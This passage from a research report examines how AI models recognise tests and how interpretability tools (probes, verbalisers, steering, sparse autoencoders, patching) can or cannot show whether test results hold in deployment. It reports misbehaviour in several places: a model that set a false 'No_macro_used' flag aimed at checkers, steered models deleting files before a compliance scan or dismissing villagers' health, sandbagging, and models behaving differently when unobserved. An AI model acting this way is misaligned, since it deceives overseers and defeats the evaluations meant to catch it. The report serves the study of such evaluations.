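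Some simple algebra shows why the paired design helps. Suppose that being a test adds $c$ to the activations and being in benchmark format adds $f$. The ordinary probe compares prompts that have both with prompts that have neither, so its direction is $c + f$. If $f$ is much larger than $c$, the probe mostly reads format. In the paired design, each side of the comparison contains both formats in equal numbers, and the difference between the averages is

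$$\frac{(c+f)+c}{2} - \frac{f+0}{2} = c.$$

Devbunova concludes that the paired probe recovers a real signal of evaluation context. But she tested it on held-out prompts from the same four sources it was trained on, so it may only have learned to recognise those sources. For example, benchmark dialogues may open in a recognisable style that has nothing to do with testing. When she tried the probe on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse, it classified every one as deployment. Either the model doesn't recognise these prompts as tests, or the probe can't detect that it does.

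Format also explains much of how well models do when researchers ask them directly whether something is a test. In Nayan and colleagues' study, the best of 37 models classified transcripts with an AUC of 0.714, compared with a human baseline of 0.819. On Devbunova's four groups of prompts, no model scored above 0.622, and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to chance.

Nayan and colleagues nevertheless argue that models' internal signal reflects more than format. They trained another kind of probe on SAD prompts and tested it on reworded versions of held-out ones. The rewording reduced Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's own accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%, but the probe's AUC stayed at 0.98 or above, so the probe does not depend on exact wording. The reworded prompts kept their meaning, however, so the probe could still have relied on subject matter that differs between the two groups.

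Heidari and colleagues avoided the format problem when building their probe by using 16 matched pairs, but they tested it on MASK questions and WildChat conversations, which differ in topic, style and length. Any of these differences might move the activations along the probe's direction. The company should therefore test its probe on pairs where only the purpose differs. It could rewrite some real requests from its logs in the style of its tests, and some test items in the style of the logs, then check whether the probe's score changes with the style or the purpose.

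### Recognition that the model doesn't state

A simpler check is to read what the model writes. A model's written reasoning sometimes includes a remark that the scenario looks like a test, and a company can count how often this happens. Heidari and colleagues checked three responses to each of 1,000 MASK prompts, using another model to score each response from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (strategic adaptation to the test). For each of the six models, at least 93.9% of responses scored 0.

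The probe couldn't predict which responses would score higher. Its correlation with the scores never exceeded 0.19 at any layer of any model. About 95% of responses tied at 0, so even a perfect ranking would only reach a correlation of about 0.4, which makes 0.19 less weak than it looks. But in four of the six models, random directions did better than the probe.

A model's silence about being tested will be even less informative if models can control what they write while reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. It reports that the model is among the best Anthropic has tested at controlling the contents of its extended thinking. Anthropic treats this, along with the model's skill at completing hidden side tasks, as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

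Anthropic looked for unstated awareness of being tested in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, using an activation verbaliser, a version of the model trained to turn activations into short written descriptions. The researchers applied it just before each of the model's replies in automated audits, in which another model sets up situations that might provoke bad behaviour. After they removed scenarios that openly mentioned testing or monitoring, 83.0% of the remaining turns showed no awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed awareness, most of it unstated.

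In one audit, a customer of a fictional credit union asked to add a beneficiary and hinted at suicidal thoughts. The model treated the customer as a person who might be in distress and offered crisis-line details. However, the verbaliser's description of the model's activations referred to the exchange as an AI safety test.

As a control, the researchers analysed about 2,700 turns from real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, inside the company. Only seven (0.3%) showed awareness of being tested, which suggests that the verbaliser doesn't report such awareness indiscriminately. But the audits involved shutdowns, crimes and emergencies, while most coding sessions don't, so subject matter could explain part of the gap. Anthropic acknowledges that false alarms could be more common in high-stakes real use. A better control would be real conversations with customers in distress.

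The verbaliser can also invent details, and Anthropic found that its judgements correlated only weakly with those of a probe built from prompts that did and did not mention testing. The researchers were more confident when both methods flagged the same transcript. Alignment scores did not obviously differ between scenarios with high rates of unstated awareness of being tested and other scenarios, which is mild evidence that the awareness had little effect.

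Recognising a grader can also make a model behave worse. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros. It used them anyway, and added a line at the top of its script setting an otherwise unused variable, "No_macro_used", to true. The verbaliser described the line as a signal to potential checkers, though the model never mentioned grading. Anthropic did not test whether this unstated awareness caused the model to add the false line.

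### Suppressing the signal by steering

To find out whether recognition affects behaviour, researchers can push the activations away from the test direction while the model works. In the simplest version, they replace the activations $a$ at each token with

$$a' = a - \alpha \hat v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the model then misbehaves on a test that it used to pass, the signal may have been holding it back.

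When Heidari and colleagues steered towards the test direction, the average awareness score rose by about 1.5 points out of 3 in Qwen3-8B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. So the direction can make a model write about tests, but this doesn't show that the weaker signal on an ordinary benchmark question influences the answer. Steering away from the test direction could hardly lower scores that were already near zero.

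Nguyen and colleagues tested whether steering could undo sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, on which it got 58.6% right. With instructions to underperform, it got 15.6%. They measured the share of lost accuracy that each intervention restored:

$$\frac{\text{steered accuracy} - 15.6}{58.6 - 15.6}.$$

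Steering with their probe directions restored less than 5%. The best of the sparse autoencoder features they tried restored 25%, which would bring accuracy to about 26%, but a feature for Japanese emoticons restored about 22%. Adding a sentence to the prompt suggesting that the model was in deployment restored 83%.

The emoticon result shows that steering in an unrelated direction can disrupt the model's compliance with an instruction, so results from a single plausible direction can be misleading. Without that comparison, the researchers might have attributed the whole 25% to the removal of test awareness. The model was also told to underperform, so the experiment doesn't show how steering would affect a model that had decided to underperform by itself.

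A model can also behave less safely when it recognises a test, which is the opposite of what safety researchers worry about. Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers at once and measured how often it complied with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. Steering towards deployment made the model safer and steering towards evaluation made it less safe, with the compliance rate changing by up to 7.5 percentage points. Steering in random directions had no such effect.

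Changing the prompt also gave mixed results. Across 35 models, average compliance was 18.0% on the plain requests. Adding a statement that a grader would assess the response lowered it to 13.2%, and adding a statement that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. Both statements may make a model more careful. A company can't assume that a test overstates how well a model behaves just because the model recognises it as a test.

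### Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after steering

Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved much better than Claude Sonnet 4 on tests of misalignment, but its outputs also identified them as tests much more often. Before releasing the frontier model in 2025, Anthropic used steering to investigate how far the better behaviour depended on this recognition (*System Card*, 2025).

The researchers first amplified the differences between the two models. Before choosing each token, they took the scores that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave to every possible next token and added the difference between those scores and Claude Sonnet 4's:

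$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{4.5} + \alpha(\ell_{4.5} - \ell_{4}).$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the combined model identified tests more often and sometimes earlier. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't mention a test but the amplified version did, which suggests that the original model also represented the scenario as a test, but too weakly for this to appear in its output.

They then chose 14 directions to suppress. Ten were features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The main test was a set of 100 honeypots, scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave.

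| Test | Stated awareness, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

As a control, the researchers also steered with ten random features at the same strength. These reduced stated awareness less than the other features did and produced no misaligned actions on the honeypots, so strong steering in an arbitrary direction wasn't enough to make the model misbehave.

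The highest figure, 8–9%, comes from the most effective of 14 directions, and most of the others produced 0–5%. On the research sabotage test, a few percent is one or a few prompts. The results are good evidence that recognition, or something close to it, contributed to the model's behaviour on some honeypots, but weak evidence of how much it contributed.

In one honeypot, the model was a company assistant that had been sharing the company's techniques with students. It learned from emails that a compliance scan was coming and that deleting files during a maintenance window would leave no log. Without steering, the model refused to delete the files. When the researchers suppressed the direction for "testing" as opposed to "conversation", it did its routine work and then deleted them. The unsteered model hadn't mentioned a test, so counting stated awareness would have missed this case.

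Suppressing the directions also changed behaviour in longer audits. In one, the model managed mining equipment and learned that toxic runoff sometimes reached three villages. Without steering, it identified the scenario as a test and declined to take part. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it kept maximising production and described the villagers' health as an acceptable trade-off. Across audits, bad behaviour increased more than it did with random features, but mostly because the model went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios. The researchers didn't find it pursuing harmful goals of its own.

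Anthropic also checked whether natural variation in the signal, without steering, went with variation in behaviour. It sampled ten responses to each honeypot from an earlier version of the model, because the final version almost always mentioned being tested. Among responses that didn't mention a test, four of the features predicted misaligned behaviour slightly better than chance. Predictions based on activations from the prompt alone were even weaker. Recognition, as far as these features capture it, therefore explains only a small part of why the model behaved well in one run and badly in another.

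Anthropic concludes that the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but that its behaviour had also improved for other reasons, since the steered model still did no worse than the unsteered Claude Sonnet 4. The comparison isn't quite even, because Claude Sonnet 4 might also behave worse if researchers suppressed whatever recognition of tests it has. Anthropic adds that the effect needn't involve strategic deception, because recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles.

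The later experiments on Claude Mythos Preview used a stricter control. Anthropic suppressed three directions, for test awareness, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when unobserved. The control directions were built in the same way from harmless sentence pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Suppressing the awareness directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour in audits, with the largest increase in cooperation with human misuse. Effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Even with these directions suppressed, the model misbehaved less than the unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These experiments used an early version of the model, so they don't directly measure the released model.

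### From a steered model to a deployed one

A steered model's score would predict its behaviour in deployment only if steering put the model into the state it is in during real use, and the published experiments don't aim for that. For example, a honeypot rate of 8% under steering doesn't imply a rate of 8% in similar real situations. Anthropic adjusted the steering strength for Claude Sonnet 4.5 by trial to get the largest visible effects without badly damaging the output. For Claude Mythos Preview, it used roughly the highest strength that kept strange outputs rare.

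Suppose the average score along the test direction is 5 in the company's test and 2 in real use. Lowering the test activations by 3 along that direction would match the real-use average, but lowering them by 8 would give an average of −3, which real use might never produce. The company could instead measure the score on its logs and set the score in the test to that value. The rest of the activations would still come from a test scenario, so the test would match real use only along that direction.

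A direction also rarely represents test recognition alone. A feature for "fake or suspicious content" should be useful in deployment too, for instance when a customer forwards a fraudulent invoice. Suppressing it might make the model gullible as well as unaware of the test. This would fit Claude Sonnet 4.5's audits, where steering mostly made the model go along with what others wanted. Anthropic can't rule out that its directions mix test recognition with ethical behaviour, but thinks this unlikely because neither the sentence pairs nor the texts that activate the features refer to good or bad conduct.

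The steered transcripts show signs that the model was in an unusual state. It deleted the student files without reasoning aloud, whereas unsteered models that misbehave in such scenarios usually reason aloud. Anthropic suggests that steering may have pushed the model into taking every available action without weighing it, or may have slightly impaired its reasoning. Comparing against steering with random features helps rule out general damage from steering, but it can't rule out damage specific to the chosen direction.

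The effect of steering can reverse as its strength changes. In a separate experiment on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic steered a feature for unsafe code in a session where the model had been searching for login credentials. Suppressing the feature stopped the search because the model no longer considered it. Strengthening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model recognised the danger and refused. A company that tried only one strength could draw the wrong conclusion about what a feature does, so it should try several and report them all. It should also run the steered model on ordinary tasks to check that its abilities are intact. In another system card, Anthropic includes a test of biology knowledge in its section on inhibiting evaluation awareness.

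A null result is also hard to interpret. If steering leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, the model may not depend on recognising the test, or it may recognise the test through a direction that the researchers didn't suppress. On the financial crimes test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions with or without steering. This is reassuring, but its responses rarely mentioned being tested even without steering, so there may have been little awareness for steering to remove.

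Researchers can judge steering more directly when they know how the model behaves outside a test, because they can compare the steered behaviour with that known target. They can't do this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on honeypots, but Hua, Qin, Marks and Nanda (2025) could in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*. As Devbunova describes it, they trained a model to show evaluation-aware behaviour and found a direction in its activations whose removal suppressed that behaviour. The result shows that steering can work when recognition of the test controls the behaviour. However, behaviour that researchers deliberately train in may depend on recognition in a simpler way than behaviour that arises in ordinary training.

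The company can make a similar comparison with its own records. Anthropic took internal Claude Code sessions in which Claude Mythos Preview had done something destructive, such as deleting files without being asked. It cut each session off just before that point and had the model continue from there. The company could do this with sessions from its office assistant, then write test scenarios about the same situations and run them with and without steering. If steering brought the model's behaviour on the tests closer to its behaviour in the resumed sessions, the company would have some reason to trust steering for similar scenarios. It would have less reason to trust steering for situations that have never appeared in its logs, such as the model having a real chance to disable its own monitoring, and it most needs a substitute for deployment in those cases.

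## What current tools cannot establish on frontier models

The argument from shared mechanism depends on researchers being able to find the mechanism that caused a test result (the second premise) and recognise it when the model processes users' inputs (the third). Current tools have trouble with both, even on models much smaller than the ones companies sell.

### Several explanations can pass the same tests

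In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR correctly on their own. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, 535.8 interpretations fitted each circuit's activations, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

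Starting from an algorithm and mapping it onto the network didn't narrow the choice of explanation. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler gates, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The researchers tested two algorithms with interchange interventions and found 159 mappings onto the network with perfect scores, including at least one for each algorithm.

When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number, which gives some hope for language models, since they learn many tasks. The researchers accept that toy networks may be unrepresentative, but they think someone would have to show why the problem disappears at scale.

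This weakens the second premise, because passing the usual tests doesn't show that M is the mechanism behind B. Any of the explanations will do for predicting the XOR network's output, since they all give the same answers on its four possible inputs. But a company needs predictions for inputs outside its test. One explanation of its model's arithmetic might be that the model adds digit by digit, and another that it has memorised common pairs. Both could fit every sum in the test but predict different answers for rarer ones. The company should look for inputs on which its explanations make different predictions, then run the model on them.

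### Effects that the intervention creates

An intervention can produce the expected answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden units. On input $x$, the units have activations $h = (x, 0, x)$, and the output is

$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

The third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always 0.

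Suppose researchers patch along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, copying from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$. The two runs differ by 4 on the first unit and by nothing on the second. The patch spreads this difference over both units and changes the activations from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is then $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, which is what the researchers would expect from a direction that carries the input, but the patch produced it by activating a unit that is otherwise dormant.

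Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on the Mary-and-John task. They used DAS to search an MLP layer that earlier researchers had found unimportant for a direction that encodes the order of the names. Patching along the direction they found reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average, whereas patching the whole layer slightly increased it. The layer's output weights map a large component of this direction to zero. When the researchers removed that component, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

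Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that the patch changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a large shift from one of them matters even if it rarely changes the answer.

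Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the ignored part is a bad test because it would reject the third unit in the toy network, which does carry the input. They calculate that patching along the remaining direction raises the output from 1 to only 1.8. However, they leave that direction shorter than length 1, which the formula for patching along a direction requires. Once it is rescaled, the output is 5 and the third unit passes. The misleading direction then passes too, so the test can't distinguish between them in this network.

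Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose a more general check, which is to patch the whole state at the same place. This involves no training, so its effect $G$ comes from the network alone. They prove that if researchers split a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole:

$$G \approx e_{\text{part}} + e_{\text{rest}}.$$

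Patching part of a model's state can therefore have a larger effect than patching all of it only if the rest of the state moves the output in the opposite direction. For example, in Tanyel and Ayvaz's study of how Qwen2.5-0.5B judges film reviews, patching the model's whole final state had the same effect as replacing the review. Patching one DAS direction within that state had three times the effect, so the rest of the state would move the output in the opposite direction by about twice the effect of replacing the review.

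The usual training objective for distributed alignment search (DAS) keeps rewarding larger effects, so the search favours directions whose effect exceeds that of replacing the whole input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the objective to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models.

A direction isn't necessarily spurious because patching along it has a larger effect than patching the whole state. In GPT-2 Small's residual stream, Makelov and colleagues found another direction with an effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole stream, and they consider it genuine because further experiments supported it. But a larger effect isn't stronger evidence that a direction is genuine. A learned direction is more worrying when it has an effect at a place where patching the whole state has none, which Tanyel and Ayvaz also observed.

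These results weaken the second premise when researchers use patching to find a mechanism, and the third when they use it to recognise one. If the company copies a "carry" from users' sums into test sums and the answers change as predicted, the patch may have created the carry. The company should also patch the whole state at the same place and report both effects, measured by how far each patch moves the model's preference. Interchange intervention accuracy can hide the fact that the carry patch has the larger effect, because it only records which answer the model prefers.

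### Features that change with the wording

Researchers often read features from a second network that imitates part of the model, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, which reproduces the output of an MLP block. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) call both "interpretable replacement networks" and test how much their features persist when the wording changes.

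The experiments used models from five families, none with more than about 2 billion parameters. Each test replaced one word with a synonym, replaced all the content words before a target word, or used a language model to rephrase the sentence, and then compared the 20 most active features before and after the change. The table gives the Jaccard index between the two sets of features for some of the networks, averaged over layers.

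| Replacement network | One synonym | Many synonyms | Rephrased sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, sparse autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An index of 0.54 means about 14 of the 20 features stayed the same, and 0.13 means about 5 did. In one example, swapping in a synonym changed the leading features from ones about culturing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture. A safety reviewer who relied on the features would have blocked the original request and allowed the reworded one.

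These figures come from adversarial examples, so they describe bad cases rather than typical ones. Some of the change may also reflect real changes in GPT-2's behavior. Replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's own next-token prediction in 21% of cases, and a good replacement network should reproduce those changes.

Ladner and Althoff therefore propose a guarantee about how closely the replacement imitates the model. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a set of activations that surrounds those produced by the paraphrases, let $f(h)$ be the value that the replacement should reproduce, and let $R(h)$ be its actual output. The replacement is δ-equivalent to the model on this set if

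$$\lVert f(h) - R(h) \rVert_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H},$$

which means that no single number in the output is off by more than $\delta$. Verification software can prove this for every point in the set, including points that nobody has tried.

For GPT-2, the gap was substantial in every layer and grew in later ones. Retraining one sparse autoencoder with this guarantee in mind reduced the proven bound by about 90%, but the researchers could still prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that they would stay in the top 20 under paraphrase. They attribute this to GPT-2's own sensitivity to wording. Their proofs also cover only one layer at a time, not yet a whole model.

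The features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on its training run. Ladner and Althoff cite research in which sparse autoencoders trained on the same model and data learned different features. They also cite a finding that automatic interpretability scores were similar for features from trained models and from models with random weights. A feature with a convincing label may therefore reveal little about what the model has learned.

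All this makes the third premise harder to check. If different features are active on users' inputs than on test inputs, the mechanism may have changed, or only the wording may differ. The company should first paraphrase its own test items and measure how much the active features change while the task stays the same. It should also repeat the comparison with a second sparse autoencoder, applying each autoencoder to both test inputs and users' inputs.

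### Do activation-reading tools help predict behaviour?

Even an unstable tool could be useful if it helped people predict what a model will do. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would This Change Your Answer?* using CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated system they developed through Anthropic's fellowship programme.

CHIVE runs a target model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from WildChat. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses and writes a yes/no question that defines it. Opus then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways to find the cause, and the target answers each edited prompt 30 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers that question for every response, which gives the rate of the behaviour before and after each edit.

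For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a script that contained the function randomNum(max, min). It described randomNum(10, 2) as returning values from 2 to 9, but the function returns values from 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When Opus renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one response.

The researchers turned each such edit into a claim that it would change the rate by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the rate moved by at least 50 points and false if it moved by at most 15. The false claims are plausible because Opus had selected those edits as worth trying. They filtered out vague mechanisms, effects that didn't recur, and edits that changed several things at once, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

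Claude Opus 4.8 then read each transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five queries to one of three tools that read Gemma's activations:

- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words, much like the verbaliser that Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview.
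- A sparse autoencoder lists the most active features, with a label for each.

The researchers repeated the test with two other predictors and measured how well each one separated true claims from false ones, using AUC.

| Evidence available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
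| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools also did not help with Qwen3-8B or with a reasoning model. Changing the number of queries made no difference, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising how Opus used the tools.

Opus did take the tools' output into account, and this sometimes led it to the wrong answer. In one case, Gemma had to look up streamers' goals on Twitch, a video site, and chose the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The natural-language autoencoder produced descriptions of famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. Without the autoencoder, Opus had leaned towards the right answer.

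The descriptions usually mentioned the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which were both already in the transcript, but almost never connected the two. They explicitly stated the cause in only three of 479 cases where an edit had changed the behaviour. This matters for the second premise, which requires a cause and not just a list of what was active.

The same kinds of tools have helped in auditing games, where researchers train a model to hide something and an auditor tries to find it. In these games, the secret often appears in the activations even though nothing in the prompt refers to it. The cause of ordinary behaviour, however, is usually somewhere in the prompt, and it is hard to tell which part matters.

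CHIVE excludes the causal methods, patching and steering, because a predictor that could intervene would come close to running the edit itself. Most of the behaviours it tests are also simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. More sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal signs.

Anthropic's system cards use interpretability tools in cases where nobody can check the answer. Suppose a tool suggests that a model saw its way around a permission check as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have respected the check had it seen the workaround as illegitimate. Karvonen and colleagues think such causal claims should count only as suggestive evidence and should ideally be followed by an intervention. They also note that most case studies in system cards don't report what a reader could have inferred from the transcript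 alone. Anthropic could add this comparison with little effort by having someone read the transcripts and write down their conclusions before seeing any tool's output.

### Long sessions and large models

Circuit studies mostly examine short prompts and single answers, and they leave much unexplained even in those cases. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their circuit-tracing method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. CHIVE uses more natural prompts, but its main experiments limited responses to 500 tokens and turned off written reasoning.

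An AI office assistant may work for hours, opening files, calling tools and writing out its reasoning. Its own text and the tool results become part of its later input. If a session contains 200,000 tokens, five queries to CHIVE's natural-language autoencoder, at up to 32 positions each, would cover at most 160 of them, or less than 0.1%, so someone has to decide which positions to examine.

The third and fourth premises must also hold at every step that affects the outcome. If a mechanism works as described with probability 0.99 at each of 100 independent decisions, the probability that it does so every time is

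$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

Patching also becomes harder. Tanyel and Ayvaz get an exact reference by replacing all of a layer's activations, but this works only if the two inputs have the same length and their positions match. Two sessions in which the assistant opens different files will almost never meet this condition. Researchers can still study one decision at a time by cutting off a session just before the decision, changing a single fact in the history, and comparing the two versions.

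Most published tests of the tools also use models well below the frontier. The largest model in Karvonen and colleagues' main comparison has 27 billion parameters. Ladner and Althoff note that methods for tracing circuits in the original network don't yet scale to frontier models, so researchers trace them in a version with replacement networks, and any errors in the replacements carry over to the results. Anthropic applies its tools to its own frontier models, but usually to questions with no independent answer to check the results against.

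### What outside evaluators can do without the weights

An evaluator without the weights can still run experiments like CHIVE's. For example, they could take a scenario in which the assistant behaved well, change one detail at a time, and measure which changes make it behave badly. This requires permission to run many prompts and, ideally, to edit the system prompt. Each of CHIVE's benchmark investigations cost about $1.90 in fees for the Claude models, excluding the cost of running the target.

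Evaluators can also train another model to predict the target's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on records of how prompt edits changed each model's responses. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. The researchers found no sign that access to its own internal state gave a model an advantage, although an earlier study of a narrower task did find such an advantage.

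Some questions cannot be settled by editing the test scenario, because no edit changes only the factor in question. To find out whether the assistant behaved well because it recognised a test, an evaluator would have to remove every sign of testing and leave everything else unchanged. The evaluator needs the developer's help to answer such questions. For example, the evaluator could specify the steering directions, strengths and random controls in advance, and the developer could run the experiment and hand over all the results.

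### Evidence that the tools are improving

Researchers have learned to measure some of these failures and then reduced them, which is the strongest evidence of progress. Ladner and Althoff made a sparse autoencoder imitate GPT-2 much more closely. Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of the excess effect from DAS by changing its objective, and released software for comparing a learned direction with whole-state patching. Both changes make the tools' measurements of a model more accurate, but they don't show that researchers can now predict its behaviour better.

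Karvonen and colleagues suggest that CHIVE's thousands of edits with known outcomes could serve as training data for better prediction tools, though they saw no gain from training activation oracles on other synthetic data. They had more success training models to predict how edits would change their own responses. Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B both improved substantially and came close to Opus 4.8, which had only read the transcripts. But the models showed no sign of using privileged information about their internals, so they only got better at predicting behaviour from behaviour.

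Other researchers have already run the pipeline on Qwen3.6-27B with 4,000 WildChat prompts (*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, 2026). If a tool that reads activations outperformed the transcript-only predictor on data like these, developers would have a much better reason to trust the tool on questions that no edit can settle.

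## Weighing mechanistic and behavioural evidence together

By this stage the company may have measured how much the model's circuits for sums in digits and in words overlap, copied carries between the two kinds of sum, and graded a sample of answers. To decide whether to release the model and what to promise about it, the company still needs to know how much weight to give each result.

### Updating a belief

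Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% corresponds to odds of 1 and 90% to odds of 9. Let $S$ be the hypothesis that the model uses the same mechanism on two kinds of input, $D$ the hypothesis that it uses different ones, and $E$ a result such as high circuit overlap. Then

$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(D \mid E)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(D)} \times \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid D)}.$$

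Suppose the company starts with 50% confidence that a pair shares a mechanism, then finds high overlap. If high overlap appears in 90% of pairs that share a mechanism and 80% of pairs that don't, the odds become 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, and the company's confidence rises only to about 53%. If the 80% figure were 10% instead, the odds would become 0.9/0.1 = 9, and confidence would rise to 90%.

The company made the same measurement in both cases, but its value depends on how often overlap is high when the mechanisms differ. Even if every pair with a shared mechanism had high overlap, finding high overlap in the weaker case would raise belief in a shared mechanism only from 50% to 56%. The weaker case is realistic, since circuits for unrelated tasks can share most of their components. Low overlap would be more informative in the weaker case, because it would lower belief from 50% to 33%.

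Researchers have few known cases for estimating these rates. Rai and colleagues found only seven pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other's prompts. Even if a new check gave no false matches on seven such pairs, its true rate of false matches could be as high as 35% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a match from a check that detects 90% of shared mechanisms would raise belief that the mechanism is shared from 50% to 72%.

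### Combining results from the same inputs

Suppose the odds from overlap are 9, and the company then finds that the model answers most word sums correctly. If this is three times as likely when the mechanism is shared, multiplying gives odds of 27, or 96%. But this is valid only if the two results are independent once we know whether the mechanism is shared. With $A$ for good accuracy, the correct calculation is

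$$\frac{P(E, A \mid S)}{P(E, A \mid D)} = \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid D)} \times \frac{P(A \mid E, S)}{P(A \mid E, D)}.$$

The last factor measures how much evidence accuracy adds once the company knows about the overlap. If both results come from the same inputs, accuracy may add little. On short, tidy sums, overlap and accuracy could both be high even if the model uses another mechanism on messier ones. If the last factor is 1.2 instead of 3, the odds are 10.8 and belief is 92%. Using separate inputs for the two measurements helps, but not if the company wrote both sets from the same template.

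A test result can also fail to hold in deployment even when the mechanism is shared. If results hold 95% of the time with a shared mechanism and 50% of the time without one, then a 50% chance that the mechanism is shared gives a 72.5% chance that the result holds. The weak overlap check raises this to about 74%, and the strong one to about 91%. The company might accept the remaining 9% risk for sums, but not for an assistant that could disable its own monitoring.

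### Four combinations

Behaviour on deployment-like inputs shows whether the model does well enough on similar inputs. Comparing mechanisms helps the company judge how far it can generalise from those results to different inputs.

| | Good behaviour on deployment-like inputs | Poor behaviour on deployment-like inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism matches the test | Release, with claims that extend to similar untested inputs | Hold back these inputs, look for the fault, then test again |
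| Mechanism differs from the test | Make a narrower claim based on the new inputs, and monitor use | Make no claim about these inputs, and restrict use or build a new test |

"Matches" should mean that the mechanism passed a causal test with controls, since overlap alone is too weak to show a match. If the test was inconclusive, the company should decide as though it had no mechanistic evidence.

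When the mechanism matches but the answers are poor, the company should look for the fault in the marking or in the layers before or after the mechanism.

Good answers from a different mechanism aren't a failure, but they mean the company can't count its thousands of digit sums as evidence about word sums. It should therefore limit its claim to inputs like the word sums it marked.

Mechanistic evidence that matches a model's good behaviour can make a company overconfident. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. A company that believes it understands a mechanism may stop monitoring too early, so it should still check some of the model's real answers after release.

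### An invented case from start to finish

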